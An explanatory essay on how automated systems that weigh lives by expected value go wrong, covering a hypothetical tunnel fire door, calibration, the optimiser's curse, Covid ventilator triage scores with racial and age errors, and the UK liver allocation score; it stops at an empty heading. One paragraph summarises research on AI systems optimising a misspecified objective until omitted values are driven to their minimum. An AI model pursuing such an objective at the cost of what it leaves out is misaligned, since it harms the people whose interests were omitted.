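# Automated safety systems that weigh human lives: how expected-value decisions on uncertain inputs cause harm

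## How a machine weighs risks to different people

Some automated systems decide whose risk of death falls and whose rises. Software that ranks patients for donor livers makes one patient wait longer when it places another higher. A driverless car that brakes hard protects the pedestrian ahead but exposes its passengers to a truck behind. A missile battery that fires at an incoming object protects the troops around it but kills an aircrew if the object is a friendly plane.

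Many of these systems rely on the same calculation, whether or not their makers describe it that way. Designers list the actions open to the system, estimate the probability of each outcome under each action, assign every outcome a value, and have the software take the action with the best average value. Mathematicians have worked with such averages since the 17th century, but safety analysts adopted them much later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces the technical use of "risk" for a statistical average of harm to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts commonly measure harm in deaths, and the risk of an accident is then the number of deaths it would cause multiplied by its probability.

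An action's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving ten people has an expected value of one life, the same as saving one person for certain.

The objective is the quantity that designers build a system to maximise or minimise, such as lives saved, years of life gained or collisions avoided. People choose it, and much of the ethics lies in that choice. Roff (2018) argues this for driverless cars in *The folly of trolleys*. A driverless car makes a long series of small choices, each based on partial sensor data and probabilities, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem, to which commentators often compare it, makes one choice and knows exactly who will die. Engineers cannot write the right answer to every dilemma into the car beforehand, but they can and do set the rewards and penalties that its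 software optimises. If the resulting objective differs from what the designers or the public wanted, it is misspecified.

### A fire door in a tunnel

In a hypothetical road tunnel, software can close a fire door when an alarm sounds. If there is a fire, closing the door saves 8 people beyond it who would otherwise die. Closing it also traps 1 maintenance worker in a section that then fills with fire-smothering gas, and he dies with probability 0.5 whether or not there is a fire. If the door stays open, he walks out unharmed.

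If the alarm has probability p of being real, closing the door saves 8p lives on average and loses 0.5, for an expected net gain of 8p − 0.5 lives. The gain is zero when p = 0.0625, or one in sixteen. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a better expected value than not acting. At a stated p of 0.10, the software closes the door, for an expected net gain of 0.3 lives.

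Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic formula, under which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease and H is the net harm to someone who does not. For the door, B is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 lives and H is 0.5, so B/H is 15 and the threshold is again 1/(1 + 15) = 0.0625.

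B and H also measure the losses from the two possible mistakes. A false alarm, which here means acting on a danger that does not exist, loses half a life. A miss, which means failing to act on a real danger, loses seven and a half. It therefore makes sense to accept up to fifteen false alarms for every real fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the less contentious example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where almost everyone would rather delay a sound plane than fly a faulty one. Scientists usually guard more carefully against announcing an effect that does not exist than against missing a real one, so evidence too weak for a textbook can still be strong enough to justify grounding a plane.

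The door's sums are easier to judge over a hundred alarms than over one.

| Share of alarms that are real | People saved beyond the door | Workers killed | Net lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| 6.25% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3% | 24 | 50 | −26 |

The number of worker deaths is the same in every row. Whether the door does more good than harm depends entirely on how often the fires are real.

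### Three ways for the sum to go wrong

If the designers leave the risk to the worker out of the calculation, closing the door is worth 8p lives, where p is the probability of fire. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so the door closes on every alarm, however faint. The operator's records would look excellent because they would show no missed fires. But at a p of 0.01, the software would calculate a gain of 0.08 lives when the true result is a loss of 0.42. A better fire detector would not fix this, because the software would still ignore the risk to the worker.

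In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this fault mathematically. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further to increase an attribute in the objective. A further theorem shows that overall value ends up below any chosen level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can increase without limit while overall value stays above a fixed level. Their example is a system that recommends online content, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimising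 any two of the four eventually reduced overall value, although optimising revenue and engagement increased it at first.

A door that can only open or close will not go that far, since each closing causes at most half a death on average and the theorem is about optimisation that continues indefinitely. But designers who keep improving such a system by its own objective, with a more sensitive detector and then a faster door, are moving in that direction, and each improvement makes the worker less safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the outcome improves, at least in theory, when the person can revise the objective at intervals as what it leaves out is depleted.

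Even when the sum includes the worker, a wrong probability can cause harm. Suppose the software gives p as 0.10, but only 3% of such alarms are real. Each closing then loses 0.26 lives on average, even though the objective is the one everyone wanted. The fault is poor calibration. A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% probability should happen.

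A model can be good at telling high risks from low ones and still be poorly calibrated. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a heart-attack model whose probabilities are all twenty times too low. It still ranks patients well, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 2% and forgoes a treatment that would have helped. A system that compares the probability with a fixed threshold can make the same mistake, however well it ranks patients.

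*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, checked against the records of 2 million patients. The models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on the usual measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model with the slightly higher score overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110. Developers of newer models often do not check calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit it more often than any other performance measure.

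A system's probabilities can be wrong for several reasons. The base rate, which is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case is considered, may differ between the place a system was built for and the place it is used. If engineers tune a detector in a tunnel where lorries often overheat and install it in one where they rarely do, its probabilities will probably be too high. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a model of irregular heartbeat that was built on the general public and gave probabilities that were too low for stroke patients at an academic hospital. Probabilities can also become inaccurate as populations and treatments change. A model that is too flexible for the amount of data behind it fits noise and produces probabilities that are too extreme. When software picks the best of many options, the option with the highest estimate often ranks first partly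 because of error in that estimate, a problem known as the optimiser's curse.

Researchers disagree about what to do with a badly calibrated model. Van Calster and colleagues recommend considering an update with data from the new setting. Swaminathan and colleagues recommend finding the cause first, because an adjustment can make things worse if, for example, the hospital that supplied the new data is unusual or is about to change its practice. Their advice seems right for the tunnel. If a week of welding caused the false alarms, scaling down every probability would leave the door open in a real fire the following week.

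Not every error of this kind causes harm. The door's error causes deaths because the software's estimate, 0.10, and the actual rate, 0.03, lie on opposite sides of the threshold. Had 7% of the alarms been real, the estimate would still have been too high, but closing the door would have been the right decision.

The remaining fault is that the list of options is too short. The system calculates whether closing the door or leaving it open is better. It cannot choose to sound a siren that gives the worker half a minute to get out, because nobody included that option. Roff cites the philosopher Allen Wood's remark that most people would never face a trolley case if trolleys were safer and better signs kept people off the tracks. Safer equipment and better warnings would also prevent many choices between one life and eight.

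Decisions about whether to act often leave out the option of finding out more first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) includes this option by setting two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and runs a test only if the probability is between them. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, as well as on the treatment.

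Asking a person is one such test. In the tunnel, a controller could check a camera before the door moves, which is worth doing if there is time and the camera shows something the detector cannot. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Designers often choose one of these based on the time available. CEBRI's *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes an official American description of a human on the loop, in which a "human-supervised" weapon selects and engages targets without further input but its operators can override it. Before the 2023 revision, US Department of Defense policy allowed such weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for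 a person to approve each response. American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials and commentators often say it does.

### Why designers use it anyway

The most obvious reason to automate these decisions is speed. If a fire takes thirty seconds, a person who needs a minute to weigh eight lives against one will decide too late.

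Software also treats the same inputs the same way at any hour. This consistency matters most where people perform poorly. Roff cites an estimate that alcohol, distraction, drugs or fatigue play some part in over 40% of fatal crashes. However, consistency also means that software repeats the same mistake whenever it gets the same wrong inputs.

People can also inspect written criteria if someone publishes them, though many formulas stay secret. A committee can argue about whether the worker should count for 0.5, but it cannot do that with a controller's hunch. *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*, part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, asks doctors to explain their allocation policies to the patients who are refused and to the public, which a written formula makes possible.

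The strongest argument for maximising expected value is that it saves more lives when the inputs are good. Swaminathan and colleagues worry about calibration but accept that prediction models can improve on clinicians' judgment. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why the gain grows with repetition. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 1 and 1.5 lives saved. In her view, a person who faces this choice once and takes the certain rescue is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always choosing the riskier one saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance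 of saving fewer than 100. Designers of mass-produced systems are in that position, and maximising an expected value is already their standard approach.

Thoma does not think this settles whether designers should copy the caution that people reasonably show in single cases or get the better total. She doubts that one answer fits every context. Her example also assumes that the hundred cases are independent and the probabilities are correct, but copies of the same software share their errors. If a hundred tunnels run a detector that reads 3% as 10%, repetition makes the loss of 26 lives more certain.

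### What a sum leaves out

The top row of the table is troubling even with perfect inputs. The door saves 80 people and kills 50, and all 50 are maintenance workers.

Adding up risks across people does not account for how the risk is divided among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so anyone minimising expected deaths must expose the one person, though many people would rather spread the danger. The method also gives no extra weight to disasters that kill many people at once. Someone using it cannot prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, because the second has fewer expected deaths.

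The objection behind these examples concerns what each person is owed. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes John Rawls's claim that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense for someone to go through a bad hour at the dentist's for better health later, because the same person benefits, but the worker gets nothing from the survival of the eight. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons (2005)* records R. M. Hare's reply that equal concern for people just means giving equal weight to their interests, and that adding up those interests does this.

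John Harsanyi's argument strengthens Hare's side. He asked what people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy and had an equal chance of each. With nine people in the tunnel and a p of 0.10, someone who might be any of them has a 5.6% chance of dying if the door is closed (one-ninth of 0.5) and an 8.9% chance if it is open (eight-ninths of 0.10). Without knowing their positions, all nine would vote to close it. Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment but allowed no knowledge of the odds, thought people would protect whoever is worst placed. Applied to each person's chance of death, that rule would keep the door open until p passed 0.5. The problem with both versions is that the real worker knows which of the nine he is.

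An absolute right not to bear risks that others impose would protect the worker, but it would also forbid anyone to drive through his town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating it as a right that can be overridden, for instance when people exchange risks on fair terms. Drivers make such an exchange, since they endanger one another and all of them get to drive. The tunnel does badly by that standard unless the worker has some protection in return.

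Defenders of the sum can answer that every rule for scarce protection favours someone. A door that never closes favours the worker over the eight. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight simple rules for allocating resources such as organs and vaccines, and finds none of them neutral. A lottery gives the same chance to a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain four months. First come, first served favours people with money and connections, who hear about treatment sooner and travel faster. Treating the sickest first passes over people who are healthier now but will be just as ill later. Saving the most lives ignores how long anyone has lived or will live.

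The answer is correct, but it does not make all rules equally good. Persad and colleagues reject "first come, first served" and "sickest first" outright, and keep "saving the most lives" as one principle to combine with others. A designer can do something similar within the sum by giving some harms extra weight, as Djulbegovic and colleagues do for patients who mind the harms of a treatment more than those of the disease. If a death that the door causes counts as much as two deaths that it fails to prevent, the threshold doubles to 0.125 and the door stays open at a p of 0.10. At that probability, the decision changes at a weight of 1.6, and the designer cannot learn from data about fires whether the right weight is higher or lower.

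## Ventilator triage scores in the Covid-19 pandemic

In early 2020, American hospitals feared that they would soon run short of ventilators. Many states already had, or quickly wrote, "crisis standards of care", which are rules for whom to treat first when hospitals cannot treat everyone. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, a review of the rules publicly available in May 2020, counts 26 states with detailed plans for ventilators. Nearly 20 states gave hospitals no explicit guidance, according to *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic*, another review of state documents.

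Under the plans, once intensive care was full, hospitals would stop treating people in order of arrival and give priority to those most likely to survive (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*). Most plans estimated a patient's chance of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. It gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, based on oxygen in the blood, blood pressure, consciousness, platelets, bilirubin (for the liver) and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means a sicker patient.

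A nurse can work out a SOFA score by hand, but a triage plan built on it makes the same kind of calculation as the software in the tunnel. The plan aims to save the most lives and uses the score to estimate each patient's chance of survival. But doctors originally designed the score to monitor intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025, *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*).

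States also drew the lines between priority classes in different places. Miller and colleagues compare three plans that other states and hospitals widely imitated.

| Where the plan was developed | SOFA score for highest priority | SOFA score for lowest priority |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | below 6 | 12 or more |
| New York | below 8 | 12 or more |
| Maryland | below 9 | 15 or more |

A patient with a score of 7 would be in the top class in New York and the second class in Pennsylvania.

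Some plans counted years of life as well as lives. Massachusetts gave patients 1 to 4 points based on their SOFA score, then added 2 points if they would probably die of other causes within five years, or 4 if within one year. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. An otherwise healthy patient with a SOFA score of 11 got 3 points and ranked ahead of a patient with a SOFA score of 5 and a year to live, who got 5 points. The first version of the system counted existing illnesses instead of life expectancy. The state changed it within two weeks, after advocates warned that it would disadvantage disabled people and minority groups with higher rates of chronic illness.

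Hospitals hardly ever used the scores to refuse anyone a ventilator. In spring 2021, a critical care doctor wrote in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources* that no hospital had yet needed to use its plan. The six Boston-area hospitals that Riviello and colleagues studied scored their patients in case of a shortage, but had enough beds and ventilators. None of the 22 Midwestern hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated a plan or ran out of ventilators between March 2020 and March 2022. Many health systems did operate under crisis standards, but the term covers any substantial change in the care a hospital can provide. The evidence of harm therefore comes from researchers who applied the rules to past patients and checked who had lived.

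### Testing the score on hospital records

*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) compared the deaths predicted by the SOFA score with actual deaths among 113,158 Black and white patients admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. The score predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In a simulation, this error kept 9.4% of all Black patients, or about 2,600 people, out of the top priority class when they belonged in it. These patients made up about four-fifths of the Black patients in the lower classes, according to a doctor who co-wrote the study, writing for Penn LDI.

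Miller and colleagues studied the same question using data from 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They took each patient's worst values from the day before and the day after admission, sorted the patients into classes under each of the three plans, and compared death rates by race. These are the results for the Pennsylvania plan.

| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
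|---|---|---|
| 0–5 (highest priority) | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–8 | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more (lowest priority) | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Chance could explain the differences in the bottom two rows, but probably not those in the top two. In comparisons of patients within the same hospital, Black patients had lower odds of death in the lowest class as well.

Black and white patients were spread across the classes almost identically, with 67% and 68% in the top class, so comparing those shares alone would have shown little disparity. An earlier study of two Florida hospitals compared only such shares and reported no disparity. Miller and colleagues point out that it did not compare survival.

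The researchers counted the patients in the wrong class by raising the thresholds for Black patients until death rates among those eligible for treatment were equal, which took two SOFA points. In a severe shortage, when only the top class is treated, this change would have moved 2,601 stays into that class under the Pennsylvania plan, or 15.6% of all stays by Black patients. Under the Maryland plan, which has a more generous threshold, it would have moved 6.5%. In a mild shortage, the Pennsylvania plan would have refused treatment in 669 stays by Black patients, and 379 of those refusals would have been mistakes by the same test.

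These counts probably overstate the number of mistakes. The method equalises the average death rate of everyone above the threshold, but a triage decision depends on the risk of the patients closest to it. Among patients with SOFA scores of 6 to 8, the death rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients. White patients' death rate rose by nearly 4 percentage points with each additional SOFA point in that range. The score therefore disadvantaged Black patients near the threshold by about half a point, at least before any adjustment for hospital. A two-point change would have put some Black patients ahead of white patients with a better chance of survival.

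Creatinine explains some of the error. It tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients with equally good kidneys, so it can add points for a kidney problem they don't have. Ashana and colleagues reduced the racial error by leaving creatinine out. But Miller and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction for platelets, and the overall disparity remained after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths, especially for Black and Hispanic patients.

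### How a score can be right on average and wrong for a group

Both of these studies used patients from before the pandemic. Hermsen and colleagues studied 7,660 people who were on life support during the pandemic, and adjusted their sample so that 90% had Covid. They fitted a model to hospitals around Chicago and tested it on ten hospitals around St Louis. Before the test, they adjusted the model's predictions to match the overall death rate in St Louis. This made its predictions right on average, but they were still wrong for particular groups.

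| Group in the St Louis hospitals | Deaths predicted from SOFA | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| Black | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% |

The errors cancel in the total because the model's predictions are too high for one group and too low for another. A hospital could safely use the model to estimate how many patients would die next month, but not to decide which patients to treat, because it would be choosing between groups whose predictions are wrong in opposite directions.

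Suppose that, within each racial group, the predictions were off by the same proportion at every score. A white patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of about 21%, and a Black patient with a predicted risk of 22% would have a true risk of about 19%. The plan would treat the white patient first, although the Black patient was more likely to live. Adjusting all the predictions by the same proportion would not change the order.

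The error for age is much larger. The score gives almost the same predicted risk to patients under 40 and patients over 80, but about 95% of the younger group would survive with treatment, compared with 69% of the older group. Adding age to the model brought predicted deaths close to actual deaths in most age groups. It also reduced the racial error, partly because Black patients tend to become critically ill at younger ages, but the model still predicted that 13.4% of Black patients would die, when 12.0% did.

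Many states removed age from their triage plans after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, which enforces laws against discrimination in health care. In Hermsen and colleagues' formula, each decade of life counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points, so a 70-year-old with a score of 4 would rank behind a 20-year-old with a score of 16. Someone who wants to save the most lives has reason to accept that ranking, but people who think older patients have an equal claim to treatment will object to it even if every prediction is right.

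### The optimiser's curse

The errors described so far are biases, which push the estimates for a whole group in the same direction. Random errors cause a different problem when someone compares many options and picks the one that looks best, as states do when they choose between triage plans. Researchers have begun to compare plans by simulation, as in *Simulating crisis triage* (2026), and a state could adopt the plan that saves the most lives in simulation.

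Suppose a state compares ten plans that would all save the same number of lives. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 lives and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The probability that all ten are too low is 1/2^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, the state picks a plan that looks better than it is, because the plan with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error in its favour.

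The average size of that error depends on the number of plans. James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated it for normally distributed errors in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | In lives, if the standard deviation is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |

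With ten plans, the winner appears about 3.1 lives better than it is, although nobody made a biased estimate.

The plans do not have to be equally good for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner is the plan with the highest estimate, and the best plan is the one that would save the most lives. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Because each estimate is unbiased, the best plan's overestimate is zero on average, so the winner's must average zero or more.

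The effect shrinks as the real differences between plans grow, because the best plan then usually has the highest estimate. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best plan is chosen 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for this case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

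The overestimate also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. Ben-Haim reproduces an example with two equally good options, each of which an analyst is equally likely to rate too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chosen option is overrated 75% of the time. If the errors always match, it is overrated only half the time, and its estimate is right on average. Simulations that test every triage plan on the same patient records probably share many errors, so 3.1 lives is likely to be too high for them. Shared errors can still make all ten plans look better or worse than they are.

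### Correcting the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the analyst believed about the options before making the estimate. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

corrected value = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The less reliable the estimate, the smaller w is, and the closer the corrected value is to the prior mean.

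Suppose plans of this kind save an average of 0 more lives than the present plan, with a standard deviation of 2. A careful study estimates that plan A saves 5 more lives, with an error of 1. A rough study estimates that plan B saves 8 more, with an error of 4. For plan A, w is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the corrected value is 4.0 lives. For plan B, w is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so the corrected value is 1.6 lives. The state should therefore choose plan A, even though the uncorrected estimate for plan B was 3 lives higher.

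If the prior is right, this removes the curse. The corrected value is the average true value of all the plans that could have produced that estimate, so it already allows for the possibility that the estimate was too high by chance. Ben-Haim objects that analysts may not know where to get the prior. In this example, the choice of plan depends on the prior. If the standard deviation of the plans' true values were more than about 4.9 lives, instead of 2, plan B would be ahead again after the correction.

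Ben-Haim prefers a method that does not need a prior. The state sets a minimum number of extra lives that the plan must save, then picks the plan whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its usual error while the plan still meets that minimum. If the minimum is 2, plan A's estimate could be off by three times its usual error and plan B's by only one and a half times, so the state picks A. If the minimum is more than 4, it picks B. Choosing the minimum is also a judgement, but a health department may find it easier than describing the distribution of plans it has never tried. Statisticians are also working on corrections that rely on the data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several and finds that cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to estimate its value, works best when the options are similar.

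When all the plans have the same prior and errors of the same size, the correction moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the same mean, so their order doesn't change. The chosen plan will fall short of its estimate, but the state could not have chosen better with the same information. The overestimate matters only if the state also compares the chosen plan with something it knows more precisely, such as the plan it already has.

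The same applies to a list of patients. Random errors of equal size make the top patients look better than they are but give no reason to reorder the list, whereas unequal errors and biases do. SOFA has such a bias even without any difference between racial groups, because scorers usually treat a missing test result as normal. Of two equally ill patients, the one whom doctors tested less thoroughly can therefore get a lower score and a higher place. Applying a common prior would not remove this bias or the racial error. If one group's predicted risks are all too high, the prior reduces the excess but doesn't eliminate it.

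### The alternatives also have victims

If doctors reject a flawed score during a shortage, they must still choose who gets a ventilator, and their unaided predictions also err. The Massachusetts plan relied on such predictions for part of its score, since doctors had to judge whether each patient would live another year or another five. Riviello and colleagues warn that bias can enter when bedside clinicians take part in scoring. One advantage of a written score is that researchers can find its errors, as Ashana and colleagues did.

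Allocating ventilators by lottery requires no predictions, but some go to patients who will die anyway instead of patients they would have saved. Persad and colleagues argue that first come, first served favours patients who can reach a hospital quickly.

Miller and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between the Pennsylvania plan and a lottery. Suppose there had been room for only the 75,937 stays in the plan's top class, every patient turned away had died, and every patient treated had the outcome in the records. Under the plan, 73,197 patients would have survived, compared with about 69,230 under a lottery for the same places. The plan would have saved more Black and white patients than the lottery, but Black patients would have gained less, with about 2.8 more survivors per 100 patients compared with 3.7 for white patients. These assumptions are crude, since only about a third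 of the patients were on a ventilator and many of the others might have survived without intensive care.

The comparison also depends on how well the score predicts who will live. On the usual measure, where 0.5 is chance, SOFA scored 0.68 among Ashana and colleagues' patients, but it did worse during the pandemic. In Hermsen and colleagues' St Louis hospitals it scored 0.54, and the three classes of the New York plan scored 0.51. A hospital that used those classes would have saved hardly more lives than one that drew lots, and its patients would not have had equal chances. The results around Chicago were a little better, at 0.61 and 0.57. *Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested three versions of the plans on 2,272 ventilated Covid patients and found that all three were only modestly good at predicting who would die within 28 days.

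SOFA barely predicts survival among the patients a hospital has to choose between, so the hospital cannot claim that using it saves more lives. This weakens the case for SOFA in a Covid surge more than the racial error does.

A more accurate score would answer this objection, but others would remain. In *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, White and Lo (2021), who had proposed one of the most prominent American plans, discuss the concern that triage rules designed to save the most lives could compound existing inequities. If poverty and discrimination have made a group sicker, even a perfectly calibrated score will give more of its members low priority. In the Boston-area hospitals, 15% of Black patients were in the lowest priority class, compared with 8% of everyone else. That result rests on only 12 Black patients, and their group's death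 rate was not clearly different from that of white patients, so it shows little about whether the score was accurate.

Miller and colleagues describe one response that reserves some ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients by expected survival only within each group. This changes the objective but not the probabilities. It would save fewer lives whenever the patients it admits are less likely to survive than those it displaces. If the score is wrong about which patients are less likely to survive, the loss of life could be small, or the reserve could even save more lives.

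The objective may also need changing because a patient's chance of survival with treatment is different from the benefit of treating that patient. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues, 2026) defines this benefit as expected survival with treatment minus expected survival without it. Suppose an intensive care bed would raise one patient's chance of living from 70% to 90% and another's from 5% to 60%. A plan that ranks patients by survival with treatment gives the bed to the first, although the second would benefit far more. The distinction matters less for ventilators, because a patient who cannot breathe has little chance without one, but it matters more when states use the same plan to allocate intensive care beds in general. The British score for donor livers tries to estimate the benefit directly.

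### Newer scores and automated triage

Some recent research tries to improve the prediction. Hermsen and colleagues' formula, which includes age, scored 0.62 in the St Louis hospitals, compared with 0.54 for SOFA alone. The higher score is an improvement, but still a weak basis for refusing someone a ventilator.

Doctors have also updated SOFA itself. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) tests the new version on a large set of intensive care records and finds similar calibration for all recorded racial groups. But the 14% of patients with no recorded race died about twice as often as patients overall, and the score predicted too few of their deaths. In a triage plan, that error would give these patients higher priority. Comparing only the recorded groups would miss the error because it leaves these patients out.

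Most triage plans use a single score from the day of triage, but some newer ones compare it with an earlier score, as *Simulating crisis triage* explains. This may help identify patients who are recovering. But if several patients compete for one ventilator each day, each new score is another chance for random error to change who gets it.

In 2022 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme that develops algorithms for battlefield and mass-casualty triage, where experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first. Its researchers try to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a trusted human decision-maker, and whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm whose choices reflect their own priorities.

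Such a match could help define the objective, for example how much weight to give the sickest patient, but it would not make the probabilities more accurate. If a medic and an algorithm both prioritized saving the most lives and relied on the same SOFA scores, they would make the same decision about every patient, including the same mistakes about the young and the old.

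## The British score that ranks patients for donor livers

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to rank most adults who need a new liver by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. The American triage plans of 2020 instead ranked patients by their chance of surviving with treatment.

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre generally chose the patient in greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group in November 2013, according to its current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later, it recommended ranking patients by benefit.

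The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes benefit as a mix of two simpler goals. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, as most national schemes do, but some of them will not live long after the operation. Ranking by utility gives the liver to whoever will live longest with it, and more of the sickest patients then die waiting. The score tries to balance the two:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

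Neither prediction can exceed 1,826 days, or five years, however long the patient is likely to live. A patient who is equally likely to die at once or to live at least five years therefore has an expected survival of 913 days, half the maximum.

The software calculates the score from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient's facts include age, the type of liver disease, several blood tests and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumours. The donor's include age, diabetes and cause of death, so the same patient has a different score for each liver. Scores also change as patients get sicker or recover, because centres must send regular updates on everyone waiting (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, 2025).

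### From the donor to a named patient

The score ranks patients only for livers from donors whose brains have died, which NHS Blood and Transplant offers nationally. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose who gets it.

A liver offered nationally goes first to people whose own liver has suddenly failed, then to some other high-priority patients, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who need several organs at once. If surgeons can split the liver, part of it may go to a child or a small adult. The software then turns to the main list of adults and randomly picks one of two groups. It picks patients with "variant syndromes" 10% of the time and ranks them by waiting time. These syndromes are problems, such as unbearable itching, that justify a transplant but do not fit the score. The other 90% of the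 time, it picks the much larger group with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer.

In the larger group, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, takes blood group into account and ranks the rest by score. NHS Blood and Transplant then offers the liver to the top-ranked patient by name, and the patient's centre has 45 minutes to reply. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next patient. After seven refusals because of a problem with the donor or the organ, every centre receives the offer at the same time and can accept it for any suitable patient.

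NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the period to September 2025. Centres transplanted 2,389 livers that they had accepted for named patients in the larger group, just over a third of all transplants in that period. Half of the donors' livers needed no more than two named offers. Some patients received many offers, most of which did not lead to a transplant, and one patient received 34 offers.

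### Why the five-year limit works against the young

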